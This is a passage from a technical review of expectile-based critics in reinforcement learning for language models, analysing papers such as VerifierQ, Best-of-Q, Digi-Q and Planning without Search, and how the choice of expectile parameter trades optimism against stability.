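Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Optimism Correction*, studied over-optimism in language models that have no separate critic. Beam search keeps several partial texts, extends each of them by one token at a time, and retains those with the highest total log-probability. Greedy decoding just takes the most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH-500), with five partial texts in the beam search. These are the percentages of correct answers:

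| Base model | GSM8K, greedy | GSM8K, beam | MATH-500, greedy | MATH-500, beam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2-1.5B | 48.7 | 56.1 | 23.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 77.0 | 51.5 | 45.0 | 40.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 85.3 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 8.8 |

Beam search helped the smallest model but badly hurt the largest. Zhang and colleagues explain this by treating the model's token scores, called logits, as Q-values. If V is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the vocabulary, the log-probability of each token is Q − V. They also assume that there are no rewards before the end and that each Q-value equals the V of the next position. When the log-probabilities are added up, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the Q-value of the latest token minus the V of the question. The partial texts share the same question, so beam search keeps those with the highest Q-values, including any that are overestimated.

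The weak point is the assumption that the Q-values are consistent from one position to the next. The model learns its logits by cross-entropy, which depends only on the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit at one position would leave the probabilities and the loss unchanged but make those logits inconsistent with the ones at the previous position. It is unclear whether the logits estimate future reward, so it is hard to say what it means for one to be too high. Beam search could also have done badly because it favors short or repetitive text, which often has a high total probability.

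The proposed remedy is an extra training term that raises V on correct, demonstrated solutions. With this term, the beam search accuracy of a 7B model fine-tuned on about 10,000 solutions rose from 54.7% to 87.9% on GSM8K and from 41.4% to 60.4% on MATH-500. Greedy decoding accuracy fell slightly, from 87.3% to 86.7% on GSM8K and from 56.0% to 53.4% on MATH-500. Raising values can correct optimism because search depends only on relative scores, so raising the well-supported ones has much the same effect as lowering the rest. The term also raises likely tokens more than unlikely ones, so it may work simply by making the model more confident in solutions like the demonstrated ones.

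None of these models used an expectile loss, so the results don't measure the effect of τ. They do show that searching over a language model's continuations can perform far worse than not searching when the score being maximized is a poor guide to correctness. Beam search also selects at every token, so overrated text has many more chances to be chosen than in a single re-ranking of finished answers.

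### Evidence from language-model agents

*Best-of-Q* (Biré, Santos and Yuan, 2026) comes closest to testing an expectile critic on new candidates from a language model. Its agents carry out tasks on live websites. At each step, a vision-language model proposes three actions based on a screenshot, and a critic trained with implicit Q-learning picks one. The critic is a small network that takes the larger model's representations of the task, the page and the action as input.

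They compared this with the same models proposing a single action, and with a random choice among the three proposals. These are the success rates on 590 tasks, averaged over three runs:

| Model | One proposal | Random choice of three | Critic's choice of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8% | 40.3% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 69.1% | 58.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.4% | 72.1% | 88.8% |

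The critic improved all three agents, and the random choices show that more proposals alone were not enough. After studying one flight search that the smallest model kept failing, Biré and colleagues concluded that the quality of the proposals limited performance more than the critic's ranking did.

The critic's task was easier because its training data included the results of its own choices. It was first trained on episodes with some random exploration among the proposals, then used to choose actions in new episodes and trained again on the results. If the critic overrated a useless click, the agent would try it and fail, and the failure would enter the next round of training. A critic trained once on a fixed log never gets this correction. Choosing among only three candidates per step, rather than sixteen, also left less room for selection error.

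Biré and colleagues used τ = 0.8 for the data from GPT-4.1, where 82% of episodes succeeded. They lowered it to 0.7 for the two Qwen models, whose data contained more failures, because a high τ led to an "over confident Q value" and poorer results. They observed the problem directly in a language-model agent, but they give no success rates for the rejected settings and no measure of the overconfidence. Their observation fits the idea that a high expectile depends too much on a few lucky successes when failures are common, and fits less well with the idea that a high τ mainly hurts by scoring good candidates too close together.

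The re-ranking results of Snell and colleagues show no sign of collapse either. In the guessing game, results with their upper-expectile critic kept improving as the number of replies rose from four to sixteen. But the replies came from a small model trained to imitate the log, which is the most favorable case for the critic, and sixteen candidates may be too few for rare, badly overrated replies to matter.

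No published study appears to have measured the inflation on a language model. Measuring it would require scoring new candidates with critics trained at several values of τ, letting the generator continue from each candidate many times, and comparing the scores with the rewards the continuations earned. The comparison would have to cover the differences between candidates as well as the average error, and small differences take many runs to measure. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 36% one with 95% confidence would take more than a thousand runs from each candidate.

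## Expectile critics as judges of reasoning steps and agents' plans

A verifier is a critic that judges whether a solution, or one step of it, is right. Most verifiers for language models learn from labelled examples, without bootstrapping. In *VerifierQ*, Qi, Tang and Zhu (2024) trained a verifier with a modified form of implicit Q-learning and used it to choose among up to 256 answers to a maths problem. That is sixteen times the largest set of candidates that Snell and colleagues gave their dialogue critics, so an overrated answer has far more chances to be chosen.

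Qi and colleagues also tried to control the critic's optimism with a term that has two expectile parameters. The term as printed doesn't do what they describe, but the critic worked well on one of their two datasets.

### Scoring every step in one pass

The critic is a fine-tuned copy of TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model. A tag follows each step of a written solution. At each tag, the model produces a logit for a plus token and another for a minus token, and the step's score is

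Q = σ(plus logit − minus logit)

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the plus logit is 2 points higher, Q is 0.88. The model scores every step in a single pass over the whole solution. In preliminary experiments, this took about a tenth of the training time needed to score the steps one by one. A separate network estimates V.

VerifierQ's training data come from Math-Shepherd, a dataset of worked solutions in which an automated search labelled each step 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. A process reward model, the usual kind of step verifier, learns to predict such labels directly. VerifierQ starts as a process reward model trained for one pass over the data, then continues with Q-learning on the same labels.

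### The halved target

If every correct step earns 1, ten correct steps earn 10 in total, which a score between 0 and 1 can't represent. Qi and colleagues therefore halve the usual target:

target for Q(s,a) = ½(R + γV(s′))

R is the step's label and γ is 0.99. As long as V is between 0 and 1, so is the target. They prove that updates of this form, with the highest next Q-value in place of V, converge to a single solution. The proof is sound, but the solution is for a different problem. Multiplying out the target gives ½R + 0.495V, which is the ordinary Q-learning target with rewards half as large and a discount factor of 0.495.

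The critic is therefore short-sighted. Suppose a solution goes wrong at some step and stays wrong. These are the exact scores of an earlier correct step, calculated from the formula:

| First wrong step | Score of the current step |
|---|---|
| The next one | 0.50 |
| Two steps later | 0.75 |
| Three steps later | 0.87 |
| Five steps later | 0.96 |
| Never, in a very long solution | 0.99 |

Each extra step roughly halves the effect of the later error. A mistake five steps away lowers the score by only 0.03, which a small model could easily miss.

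The same arithmetic limits optimism, because half of a step's score comes from its own label and even a V of 1 adds only 0.495. Suppose the behaviour policy takes the right step half the time, and one wrong step ruins all the later ones. In a long solution, a correct step scores 0.66 if V is the average and 0.90 if V is the 0.9 expectile. In the earlier ten-step task, where only the final result earned a reward, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the estimate from 0.001 to 0.35.

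Halving the target also limits the build-up of errors. In the earlier example with equally good actions, false optimism levels off at 1.7 points instead of 86.

Rewarding only a correct final answer would also have kept the scores between 0 and 1, without halving anything. But the critic would have lost the step labels, which mark where a solution went wrong.

### A loss with two expectiles

In implicit Q-learning, V minimizes one expectile loss. VerifierQ trains V on the difference between two:

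α · ( E[L_τ₁(Q̂ − V)] − E[L_τ₂(Q − V)] )

L_τ is the expectile loss with parameter τ, Q̂ is a slowly updated copy of Q, and α is 1. The average on the left is over steps a target policy would take, and the average on the right is over logged steps. Qi and colleagues set τ₂ to 0.9. They set τ₁ to 0.3 for the grade-school problems of GSM8K and to 0.5 for the competition problems of MATH.

They modelled the term on conservative Q-learning, which lowers the average Q-value of the target policy's actions and raises that of the logged actions. In their account, a low τ₁ weakens the lowering and a high τ₂ strengthens the raising, so the estimates should approach the best logged value while staying within conservative limits. They offer this as intuition and acknowledge that a rigorous proof would take more work.

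The printed formula behaves differently. In the pseudocode, both averages use the same batch of logged steps, and Q̂ stays close to Q, so we can start with a single Q-value for both. Write u = Q − V as before, with τ₁ = 0.3 and τ₂ = 0.9:

- When V is too low, the loss is 0.3u² − 0.9u² = −0.6u².
- When V is too high, the loss is 0.7u² − 0.1u² = 0.6u².

For a step with Q = 0.6, this gives the following values, alongside an ordinary expectile loss:

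| V | Two-expectile loss | Ordinary loss, τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.096 | 0.016 |
| 0.8 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.024 | 0.036 |
| 0.2 | −0.096 | 0.144 |
| 0.0 | −0.216 | 0.324 |

The ordinary loss has its minimum at V = 0.6, the correct value. The two-expectile loss has no minimum and keeps falling as V falls. Its slope with respect to V is 1.2 × |Q − V|, which is never negative, so gradient descent never raises V. If V starts above Q, it slows as it approaches Q and could in principle stop there, but if it overshoots, it keeps falling at an increasing rate. If similar states have different Q-values, V can't match all of them, so it falls past them without stopping.

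For any τ₁ below τ₂, the slope is 2(τ₂ − τ₁) × |Q − V|. Lowering τ₁ or raising τ₂ makes V fall faster, the opposite of the intended effect. Reversing the signs of the two losses would instead make V rise without limit.

The result changes somewhat if Q̂ and Q differ. If Q̂ is 0.62 and Q is 0.60, for example, the loss has a shallow local minimum at V ≈ 0.623, and V can stay there as long as it never drops below 0.59. If Q̂ is lower than Q, the loss has no such minimum.

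The term is most likely to work if we take the formula literally and let Q̂ score a different set of steps. Suppose the critic overrates the target policy's step at 0.8 and gives the logged step 0.6. V can then settle at 0.83, above both scores. This is optimistic, but V is now higher than the estimate the term was supposed to restrain.

### Where the argument goes wrong

The supporting argument wrongly treats each expectile loss as the expectile itself, and so approximates the whole term as the lowest Q-value under the target policy minus the highest Q-value in the data. A loss measures the squared distance between V and the Q-values, and changing that distance is not the same as raising or lowering the Q-values.

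The term could be repaired by using the expectiles themselves and training Q instead of V on them. Minimizing it would then push the target policy's Q-values down and the logged ones up. With τ₁ = 0.3, however, steps rated above the expectile would get a weight of 0.3 in the downward push, and steps rated below it would get 0.7. The most overrated steps would therefore receive less than half the correction of the lowest-rated ones. The conservative penalty of Snell and colleagues instead pushes hardest on the tokens with the highest Q-values. So the repaired term would be more optimistic than an ordinary penalty, but mainly because it is weakest where overestimation is worst.

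It is unclear how V changed during the experiments. If it had fallen without limit, the targets would have become very negative, every Q-value would have approached zero, and the critic could not have ranked answers. The trained critic did rank them, so something must have stopped V from falling that far. Perhaps training was too short, or the network's output couldn't go below zero.

If V fell to zero and stayed there, the target would be R/2. VerifierQ would then be a process reward model trained on halved labels with a squared-error loss, and the expectiles would have no lasting effect on the scores.

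Alternatively, the code may add the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other. The weights would then be τ₁ + τ₂ when V is too low and 2 − τ₁ − τ₂ when it is too high. This would be an ordinary expectile loss with τ halfway between the two parameters, or 0.6 for GSM8K and 0.7 for MATH. VerifierQ would then be implicit Q-learning with a halved target and a moderate τ. Both readings are guesses about the code, but anyone with access to it could quickly check them.

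Qi and colleagues later presented the work at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference. The abstract of that version still describes an "adjustable two-expectile Conservative Q-learning" and a bounded target, but it includes no formula, so it's unclear whether they changed the sign or the pseudocode. It describes the benefit more precisely, as the ability to tighten Q-values around the true maximum "more flexibly than IQL alone" (IQL is implicit Q-learning). It omits the 2024 abstract's claim of improved efficiency and robustness.

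### Results on maths problems

For the 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues trained a generator on MetaMath, another collection of maths solutions, and sampled 256 answers to each question in the full GSM8K test set and to each of 500 problems from MATH. Each critic scored an answer by its lowest-scoring step, so one step that looked wrong gave the whole solution a low score.

On both datasets, VerifierQ chose correct answers more often than the process reward model, whether that model had gone through its training data once or twice. The second pass made the process reward model worse, probably through overfitting, so VerifierQ's gain did not come just from more training on the same labels. VerifierQ took about 10 hours of computing time per pass, compared with 4 for the process reward model.

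On GSM8K, VerifierQ's accuracy kept improving as it chose from more answers. The answers came from a new generator, not from the training data, so this result is evidence about how the critic handles novel candidates. If the critic had often given its top scores to nonsense, choosing from more answers should eventually have lowered its accuracy. Selection error may still have reduced accuracy somewhat, but not enough to reverse the trend.

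The results on MATH were much less favorable. Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no critic, beat every verifier. (Qi and colleagues write in one sentence that VerifierQ beat majority voting on both datasets, but note in the same passage that every method fell short of majority voting on MATH.) They suggest that a 1.1-billion-parameter model may be too small to judge these problems. A critic that picks a single answer is also more vulnerable to its own errors than a vote, which pools all 256 answers.

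On GSM8K, VerifierQ also beat two Q-learning critics that lacked the two-expectile term. One was implicit Q-learning with τ = 0.9, and the other, which learned the average value of the continuations in the data, did about as well as the process reward model. Qi and colleagues credit the difference to their conservative term, but they tested implicit Q-learning at only one value of τ and their own method at five values of τ₁. If a moderate τ is better than 0.9 here, implicit Q-learning at 0.6 or 0.7 might have matched VerifierQ.

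The experiments also give the critic little chance to benefit from looking ahead. In a finished solution, the lowest score usually belongs to the wrong step, and the process reward model already has a label for that step. Bootstrapping mostly changes the scores of earlier steps, which rarely decide the ranking. Bootstrapping should matter more when the critic compares half-finished solutions, because the later steps don't exist yet and can't be scored.

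Bootstrapping might still help with finished solutions if some labels are wrong. If the search mistakenly labels a good step 0 and all the later steps are right, a process reward model gets a target of 0 for that step. With the halved target, the step's target can be as high as 0.49, while the target for a step that ruins the solution stays near 0. This could make VerifierQ do better for a reason unrelated to optimism, though Qi and colleagues did not test it.

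### The τ₁ sweep and the token-swap test

Qi and colleagues studied the effect of optimism by training critics with τ₁ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, keeping τ₂ at 0.9. A τ₁ of 0.3 generally gave the best results, but accuracy on MATH was more sensitive to τ₁ and was highest at 0.5. They conclude that 0.3 brings the estimates closer to the maximum Q-value.

However, the sweep measured accuracy rather than the distance between Q and the true maximum, and one can improve without the other. The best-performing values also fit poorly with the idea of a lower bound, which requires a τ₁ close to 0.

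In the printed formula, τ₁ affects only how fast V falls. The speed is proportional to τ₂ − τ₁, which drops from 0.8 to 0 across the sweep. At τ₁ = 0.9 the two losses cancel almost completely, so V would barely be trained. If the code adds the losses instead, the sweep covers ordinary expectiles from 0.5 to 0.9, with the best results at 0.6 and 0.7. So the sweep could test either optimism or something close to a learning rate, depending on which formula the code uses.

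The main comparison uses the settings that did best in the sweep. If Qi and colleagues chose them on the same test questions, some of VerifierQ's lead comes from that choice. With 500 questions, the standard error of an accuracy can be as large as 2.2 percentage points, so small differences between settings on MATH could be due to chance.

Qi and colleagues examined overestimation more directly with a token-swap test, in which they replaced important tokens in a solution with incorrect ones and compared the critics' scores. The process reward model generally scored the incorrect tokens higher than VerifierQ did. Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that VerifierQ is less prone to overrating unfamiliar text.

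This case study did not count how often each critic made a mistake, and it compared critics whose scores are on different scales. If V is near zero, the halved target makes all of VerifierQ's scores about half as high as the process reward model's. VerifierQ would then give lower scores to incorrect tokens without being any better at recognizing them. A fairer measure would be how far each critic's score drops when a correct token becomes an incorrect one.

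The test also doesn't isolate the expectile's effect, because a process reward model differs from VerifierQ in both its target and its loss. Running the token-swap test on VerifierQ critics trained with different values of τ₁ would have been more informative. A swapped token may be easier to detect than the mistakes that remain after best-of-256 selection, which are the ones the critic scores highest.

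### An agent that reads the critic's predictions

*Planning without Search* (Hong, Dragan and Levine, 2025) uses an expectile critic to help an agent revise its plans. Before each action, a GPT-4 agent writes a thought, a short statement of what it intends to do next. The critic estimates how likely that thought is to lead to particular outcomes, and the agent reads the estimates as text. The critic therefore does not shift token probabilities or re-rank candidates.

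The critic's Q-value, Q(s, a, g), takes a goal g as an extra input and estimates the likelihood of reaching that future situation after thought a in state s. The training losses are those of implicit Q-learning with the goal added, and τ is 0.8 in all three tasks that Hong and colleagues tested. The network is tiny, with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 units. It works on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the thought and of a summary of the interaction so far.

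At each turn, a language model describes two possible good outcomes and two bad ones, and the critic scores all four. In one published example, an agent tries to persuade a sceptical person to give to a charity, and plans to talk about the charity's achievements. The critic gives 0.11 to the person becoming intrigued and 0.58 to the person remaining unconvinced. The agent's new plan is to address the scepticism directly and offer financial reports.

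Hong and colleagues ran each version of the agent 100 times on a simulated online shop, on the social deduction game Avalon, and on persuading a simulated donor to give up to $2:

| Agent | Shopping success | Avalon wins | Average donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 27% | 21% | $0.54 |
| Critic gives a single success score | 27% | 25% | $0.53 |
| Agent picks from five thoughts, no revision | 30% | 28% | $0.61 |
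| Full method | 48% | 47% | $0.87 |

The full method did much better than the agent without a critic. It also matched or narrowly beat agents that simulate 30 possible futures before acting, the best of which scored 48%, 42% and $0.78. The full method's 47% win rate over 100 games has a margin of error of about 10 points, so its lead over 42% may be due to chance. Its speed advantage is clearer, since it took about 5 seconds per decision in the shop, compared with 46 for the best search method.

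Of these versions, the single success score is the most similar to the other critics that score text, and it barely helped. Hong and colleagues never had the critic pick the best of several thoughts. In the version with five thoughts, the agent chooses, so we can learn little from their results about how well the critic ranks. They also did not train a critic with τ = 0.5, so the contribution of the expectile is unknown.

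### Optimism about bad outcomes

Hong and colleagues interpret the Q-values as likelihoods, but with τ = 0.8 they are likelihoods under an implicit policy that favors thoughts leading to the goal. Each goal has a different implicit policy, and this includes bad goals.

Suppose the agent's choice of thought at some point in a conversation decides whether the donor gives, and 30% of logged thoughts lead to a donation and 70% to a refusal. At τ = 0.8, the expectile multiplies the odds by four, so V is 0.63 for the donation and 0.90 for the refusal. These add up to 1.53, although only one of the two outcomes can happen. The 0.90 would be right for an agent that was trying to get refused, but it overstates the risk for an agent that wants the donation. When the goal being scored is a bad outcome, the critic's optimism about reaching it therefore makes the plan look worse than it is.

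Inflated estimates can mislead an agent that reads them, even when they would leave a ranking unchanged. An agent that sees a 0.63 chance of success instead of 0.30 may keep a weak plan. Showing it the estimated chances of both good and bad outcomes probably offsets some of this, since the expectile inflates both.

The choice of training goals may distort the scores further. Hong and colleagues describe each goal as a later state from the same logged interaction, so the critic is trained only on outcomes that happened. With a discount of 0.99 per turn, every such target in a ten-turn conversation would be about 0.90 or higher. The much lower scores in the published examples must come from how the network generalizes, or from sampling details that they don't describe.

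Hong and colleagues report no comparison between these scores and what happened afterwards. With a simulated donor, they could easily check by collecting imagined outcomes that the critic scored near 0.6, letting the conversations continue without revising the thought, and counting how many of those outcomes occurred. A language model would have to judge whether each one had occurred, which would add some error, but an inflation from 0.30 to 0.63 should still be easy to see.

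### A phone agent's critic without an expectile

Some critics for agents have the same two networks as implicit Q-learning but no expectile. *Digi-Q* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains Q and V on logged attempts to operate an Android phone. It fits V with ordinary squared error to the Q-values of actions sampled from the policy, so V estimates their average. The τ in its pseudocode is the speed at which the target networks follow the trained ones, not an expectile level. The critic ranks 16 possible actions for each screenshot, and the agent learns to imitate the best one if its Q-value is above V.

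On web-shopping tasks, this raised the success rate to 58.0%, from 25.0% for the policy that collected the data. Results improved as the number of actions rose from 1 to 16, so a critic can usefully rank that many new actions without an upper expectile. A version that learned from the total reward after each action, without bootstrapping, reached only 37.5%. Neither version has an expectile, so comparing them isolates the effect of bootstrapping, which the LMRL Gym results could not do.

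Bai and colleagues also tested the critic itself, which few of these studies do. They labelled 483 states by hand according to whether the action made progress, and measured how often the sign of the critic's advantage agreed with the label. The test can show whether the critic separates good actions from bad ones, but it can't detect any inflation common to all the scores, because the advantages were first shifted to have a mean of zero.

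## How the choice of expectile parameter trades optimism against stability

Raising τ moves V closer to the value of the best logged actions. Kostrikov and colleagues warn that a higher τ also makes V harder to fit, so they tune it. The best choice depends mostly on how rare good actions are in the log and how reliable the Q-values are.

### Why a high τ is harder to train

The expectile loss weights underestimates τ/(1 − τ) times as heavily as overestimates, which is 9 times at τ = 0.9 and 99 times at τ = 0.99. Training corrects underestimates faster than overestimates by the same ratio. The table shows how long it takes to halve each kind of error at other values of τ, assuming that all actions in a state have the same Q-value and that plain gradient descent halves any error in V in 100 steps at τ = 0.5. The last column instead shows where V settles if the critic correctly scores 99 actions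 at 0 and wrongly scores one at 10.

| τ | Steps to halve an underestimate | Steps to halve an overestimate | V with one false score of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 | 71 | 167 | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | 56 | 500 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 51 | 5,000 | 5.00 |

At τ = 0.99, a single false score in a hundred lifts V halfway to that score. Even if the Q network soon corrects it, V needs 5,000 steps to lose half of the error. (Most critics use optimizers that rescale each step, so real times will differ, but the imbalance between the two directions should remain.)

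Bootstrapping also passes the error to earlier states. If the actions that led to this state were each one of a hundred equally good actions, the false score raises V by 2.5 points one state earlier and by 1.25 points two states earlier. At τ = 0.9, the increases are 0.07 and 0.006.

The loss treats rare good replies and overestimated Q-values the same way, so a high τ helps only if most of the unusually high Q-values are right. Rare successes also make V noisier at a high τ when the log is small, even if every Q-value is correct.

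### What a low τ fails to join up

With a low τ, the critic can miss a good outcome that requires several good choices from different logged examples. Suppose a support agent can open a conversation cautiously or ambitiously. The cautious opening always earns partial credit of 0.3. After the ambitious opening, one logged continuation in ten solves the problem and earns 1, while the others earn nothing.

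A critic that estimates the average return scores the ambitious opening at 0.1, below the cautious one. By the odds formula, the ambitious opening scores higher only when τ is above 0.79. If the agent needs two such continuations in a row, this threshold rises to 0.92.

If the ambitious opening needs two good continuations, only about one logged conversation in a hundred that starts with it would contain both, and a small log might contain none. A critic trained with an upper expectile can still combine good choices from different conversations, because the raised value at the second choice becomes part of the target for the first. But this helps only if the generator can produce the good continuations when it is deployed. If a perfect critic re-ranks samples at each choice, the ambitious opening is better with four or more samples when it needs one good continuation, and with eight or more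 when it needs two.

### Settings on simulated robots

Kostrikov and colleagues used τ = 0.9 for the AntMaze tasks, where an agent has to join pieces of different routes, and 0.7 for locomotion and two sets of tasks in which a robot arm or hand manipulates objects. When they varied τ in AntMaze, larger values gave better results, and they describe a large expectile as crucial for tasks of this kind.

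In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023) started from the official settings of implicit Q-learning and changed one at a time. A high τ lowered the total score over nine locomotion datasets by 16.2%, or about 110 points. Removing reward normalization lowered the score by 17.2%, and using a lower learning rate for the policy reduced it by 14.4%, so τ mattered about as much as these two settings, which have nothing to do with optimism.

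These scores are for the trained policy, which, unlike a re-ranked generator, learns from examples whose weights depend on V. A higher V at a state reduces the weight of every example from that state, so raising τ without adjusting β changes which examples the policy learns from, even if the critic ranks actions just as well. Part of the 16.2% may come from this effect rather than from unstable values.

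In *PIQL*, Han, Afifi and Marot (2026) also object that a fixed τ needs tuning for each dataset. They ran implicit Q-learning with τ at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on ten locomotion and AntMaze datasets, and scores on the same dataset varied considerably with τ. This sensitivity is more of a problem for text, where a developer with only a log of conversations can't try several values in a simulator and measure the resulting policies directly.

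### Results by τ on language tasks

Snell and colleagues made the fullest comparison on language models, training critics at τ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the guessing game and for human Wordle games. The table gives the average scores of their token-level critics. β is the steering strength, and β = ∞ means the critic alone chose every token. The guessing-game scores use the "y/n" reward and have margins of error of 0.13 to 0.19, while the Wordle margins are about 0.03.

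| τ | Game, β = 4 | Game, β = 8 | Game, β = 16 | Game, β = ∞ | Wordle, β = 4 | Wordle, β = 8 | Wordle, β = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −6.87 | −6.39 | −6.19 | −5.91 | −2.24 | −2.26 | −2.23 |
| 0.7 | −6.65 | −5.92 | −5.69 | −5.57 | −2.23 | −2.18 | −2.18 |
| 0.8 | −6.88 | −6.28 | −5.99 | −5.64 | −2.13 | −2.13 | −2.31 |
| 0.9 | −7.01 | −6.35 | −6.17 | −5.89 | −2.30 | −2.26 | −2.36 |

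In the guessing game, τ = 0.7 did best at every steering strength, and at τ = 0.9 the advantage over the average critic almost disappeared. On Wordle, the best value was 0.8, and at β = 16 the critic with τ = 0.9 did 0.13 points worse than the average critic, well outside the error margins. This is the clearest sign in these results that too much optimism can hurt a language model's critic. However, the margins probably reflect variation between games rather than between training runs, so retraining could change the order of close results.

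These are the best scores at each τ over the four steering strengths, for all three versions of the guessing game's reward, with plain imitation for comparison:

| Critic | Ordinary reward | "y/n" reward | Stricter reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no critic | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |
| τ = 0.5 | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| τ = 0.7 | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.64 |
| τ = 0.8 | −5.30 | −5.64 | −6.65 |
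| τ = 0.9 | −5.35 | −5.89 | −6.57 |

The best τ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9 as the reward moves further from what people in the log were trying to do. We would expect this pattern, because questions that suit an unusual reward are rarer in the log, and a higher τ is needed for them to influence the critic. But the evidence for it is weak. Under the ordinary reward, all the critics performed similarly. Under the stricter one, the three upper expectiles clearly beat the average critic but differed from one another by less than their margins of error.

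The critics that re-rank whole replies were much less sensitive to τ. At τ = 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, they scored −7.08, −7.12 and −7.01 with four replies, and −6.04, −6.15 and −6.12 with eight. This may be because they apply the expectile once per turn instead of at every token, so errors have fewer chances to build up, but they also lack the conservative penalty.

On Reddit comments, Snell and colleagues tried only one upper expectile, τ = 0.6, so we can't tell from their results where optimism becomes harmful. The results do show that τ and β interact. In the toxicity task, the average critic got a higher reward than the upper-expectile critic at the same β (−1.60 against −2.15 at β = 1, and −0.34 against −0.47 at β = 4). But its comments were less varied, with an entropy of 111 nats against 151 at β = 4.

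Interpolating between the tested settings suggests that the two critics reach similar rewards at the same entropy. At 199 nats, the average critic scored −0.96, and the interpolated score for the upper-expectile critic is about −0.94. In this task, raising τ from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore acted much like lowering β. That could be because most comments are not toxic, and a higher τ narrows the gaps between actions when most lead to good outcomes. Anyone who compares values of τ at a single β may mistake a change in steering strength for a change in the critic's quality.

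Qi and colleagues also varied an expectile parameter in VerifierQ, but the formula they print leaves it unclear what that parameter controls.

### Changing τ during training

All tests of alternatives to a fixed upper expectile come from control tasks, not language. Omura and colleagues start with a high τ and lower it steadily to 0.5. They argue that early optimism speeds up learning and leads the agent to try the actions it overrates, which corrects its estimates of them. By the end of training, the policy has mostly settled, so an accurate estimate is more useful than an optimistic one.

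They tested the schedule on ten simulated locomotion tasks, each with a maximum score of 1,000. The agents collected new experience throughout. These are the average final scores:

| Starting τ | τ stays fixed | τ falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 713.6 | not reported |
| 0.7 | 730.7 | 720.2 |
| 0.8 | 683.4 | 742.1 |
| 0.9 | 588.2 | 746.1 |
| 0.95 | 364.9 | 736.1 |

With τ fixed at 0.5, the same algorithm scored 657.9. Moderate optimism helped, but at τ = 0.95 the score fell to about half of the best fixed result. On the humanoid running task, agents with τ fixed at 0.7 learned faster at first than agents with a scheduled τ, then became unstable and lost much of their score.

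The schedule's main benefit was that the starting value barely mattered. Its best result was only 15 points above the best fixed result, and the confidence intervals overlap (732.0 to 758.5 and 715.3 to 745.7). The schedule also reduced the final overestimation of Q-values to about the level of the ordinary algorithm.

This schedule would probably not suit a critic trained once on a log. In the experiments of Omura and colleagues, the expectile covers actions sampled from the current policy, so when τ reaches 0.5, the critic estimates the average for a policy that has already improved. In implicit Q-learning, the expectile covers logged actions, which never improve. A critic trained for long enough at τ = 0.5 would return to estimating the average value of the logged actions, and its estimates would no longer combine the good choices in the log. A developer could avoid this by stopping the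 schedule at, say, 0.7, but would then have to choose that final value.

Han and colleagues set τ automatically, and in their experiments it rose during training. Their method first trains a model of the behaviour policy. For each batch of logged actions, it forms one vector of the probabilities that this model assigns to the actions and another of the probabilities that the policy in training assigns to them. It then projects the first vector onto the second and sets τ to the average entry of the projection, limited to the range from 0.5 to 1. This is meant to make the critic more optimistic while the trained policy stays close to the data and less optimistic if it moves away.

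On AntMaze and kitchen tasks, τ rose within a range of roughly 0.75 to 0.9. The total score on six AntMaze datasets was 500.0, against 378.0 for implicit Q-learning, and the locomotion total was 738.9, against 692.4. However, Han and colleagues also changed how the policy learns from the critic, and in their ablation they varied the batch size but not the rule for τ, so the gain could come mostly from the new policy step.

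The projection also doesn't measure how close the two policies are. If they are identical, the projection equals their probabilities, so τ is the average of those probabilities and not 1. For continuous actions these are probability densities, which depend on the units of the action, so rescaling a robot's controls could change the critic's optimism. The rule would fail for whole replies. A reply of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, has a probability of about one in a million, so τ would stay at its lower limit of 0.5. The rule could at least produce a usable number for single tokens.

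### Lower expectiles against errors in a model

Some methods set τ below 0.5 to make estimates cautious. *Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Lower Expectile Q-Learning* (Park and Lee, 2024) introduces LEQ, an algorithm that does this. The agent first learns several models from logged data to predict the next state and reward. It then uses them to generate ten-step sequences and trains on the predicted returns.

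A policy tends to exploit any model that wrongly predicts success. LEQ therefore trains its Q-values on a lower expectile of the imagined returns, which gives more weight to the lower returns. Logged transitions don't have this modelling error, so LEQ uses an ordinary squared error for them.

This is compatible with the upper expectile in implicit Q-learning because the two apply to different kinds of variation. It makes sense to lean towards the best action because an agent can choose it, but the agent can't choose which of its models is right. A critic could in principle use an upper expectile over actions and a lower one over uncertain predictions. Kostrikov and colleagues already do roughly this by taking the lower of two Q networks' predictions.

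On the six AntMaze datasets that Kostrikov and colleagues used, LEQ scored about 389 in total and implicit Q-learning scored 378. On two datasets from an even larger maze, LEQ scored 82 in total and implicit Q-learning scored 24. When Park and Lee replaced the lower expectile with a penalty based on disagreement between Q networks, the total over all eight datasets fell from 461.8 to 338.9. Caution about imagined returns evidently helped, but high scores also depended on several other parts of the design. For example, using only the return after one imagined step reduced the total to 373.5.

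A lower expectile can correct only errors that vary between predictions. In the medium-sized mazes, some positions lie close together on opposite sides of a wall, and all the learned models wrongly predicted that the agent could pass through the wall. Every imagined return was too high, so the lower expectile was too. In locomotion tasks, the models sometimes failed to predict that the robot would fall, and scores collapsed during training. A critic trained with a simulated user could have the same problem if every version of the simulated user is too easily persuaded.

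A lower expectile also penalizes real randomness in the outcomes as if it were modelling error. The vague question from the guessing game averages −8.4, but its expectile at τ = 0.1 is −9.8, even if the model predicts the probability of each answer perfectly.

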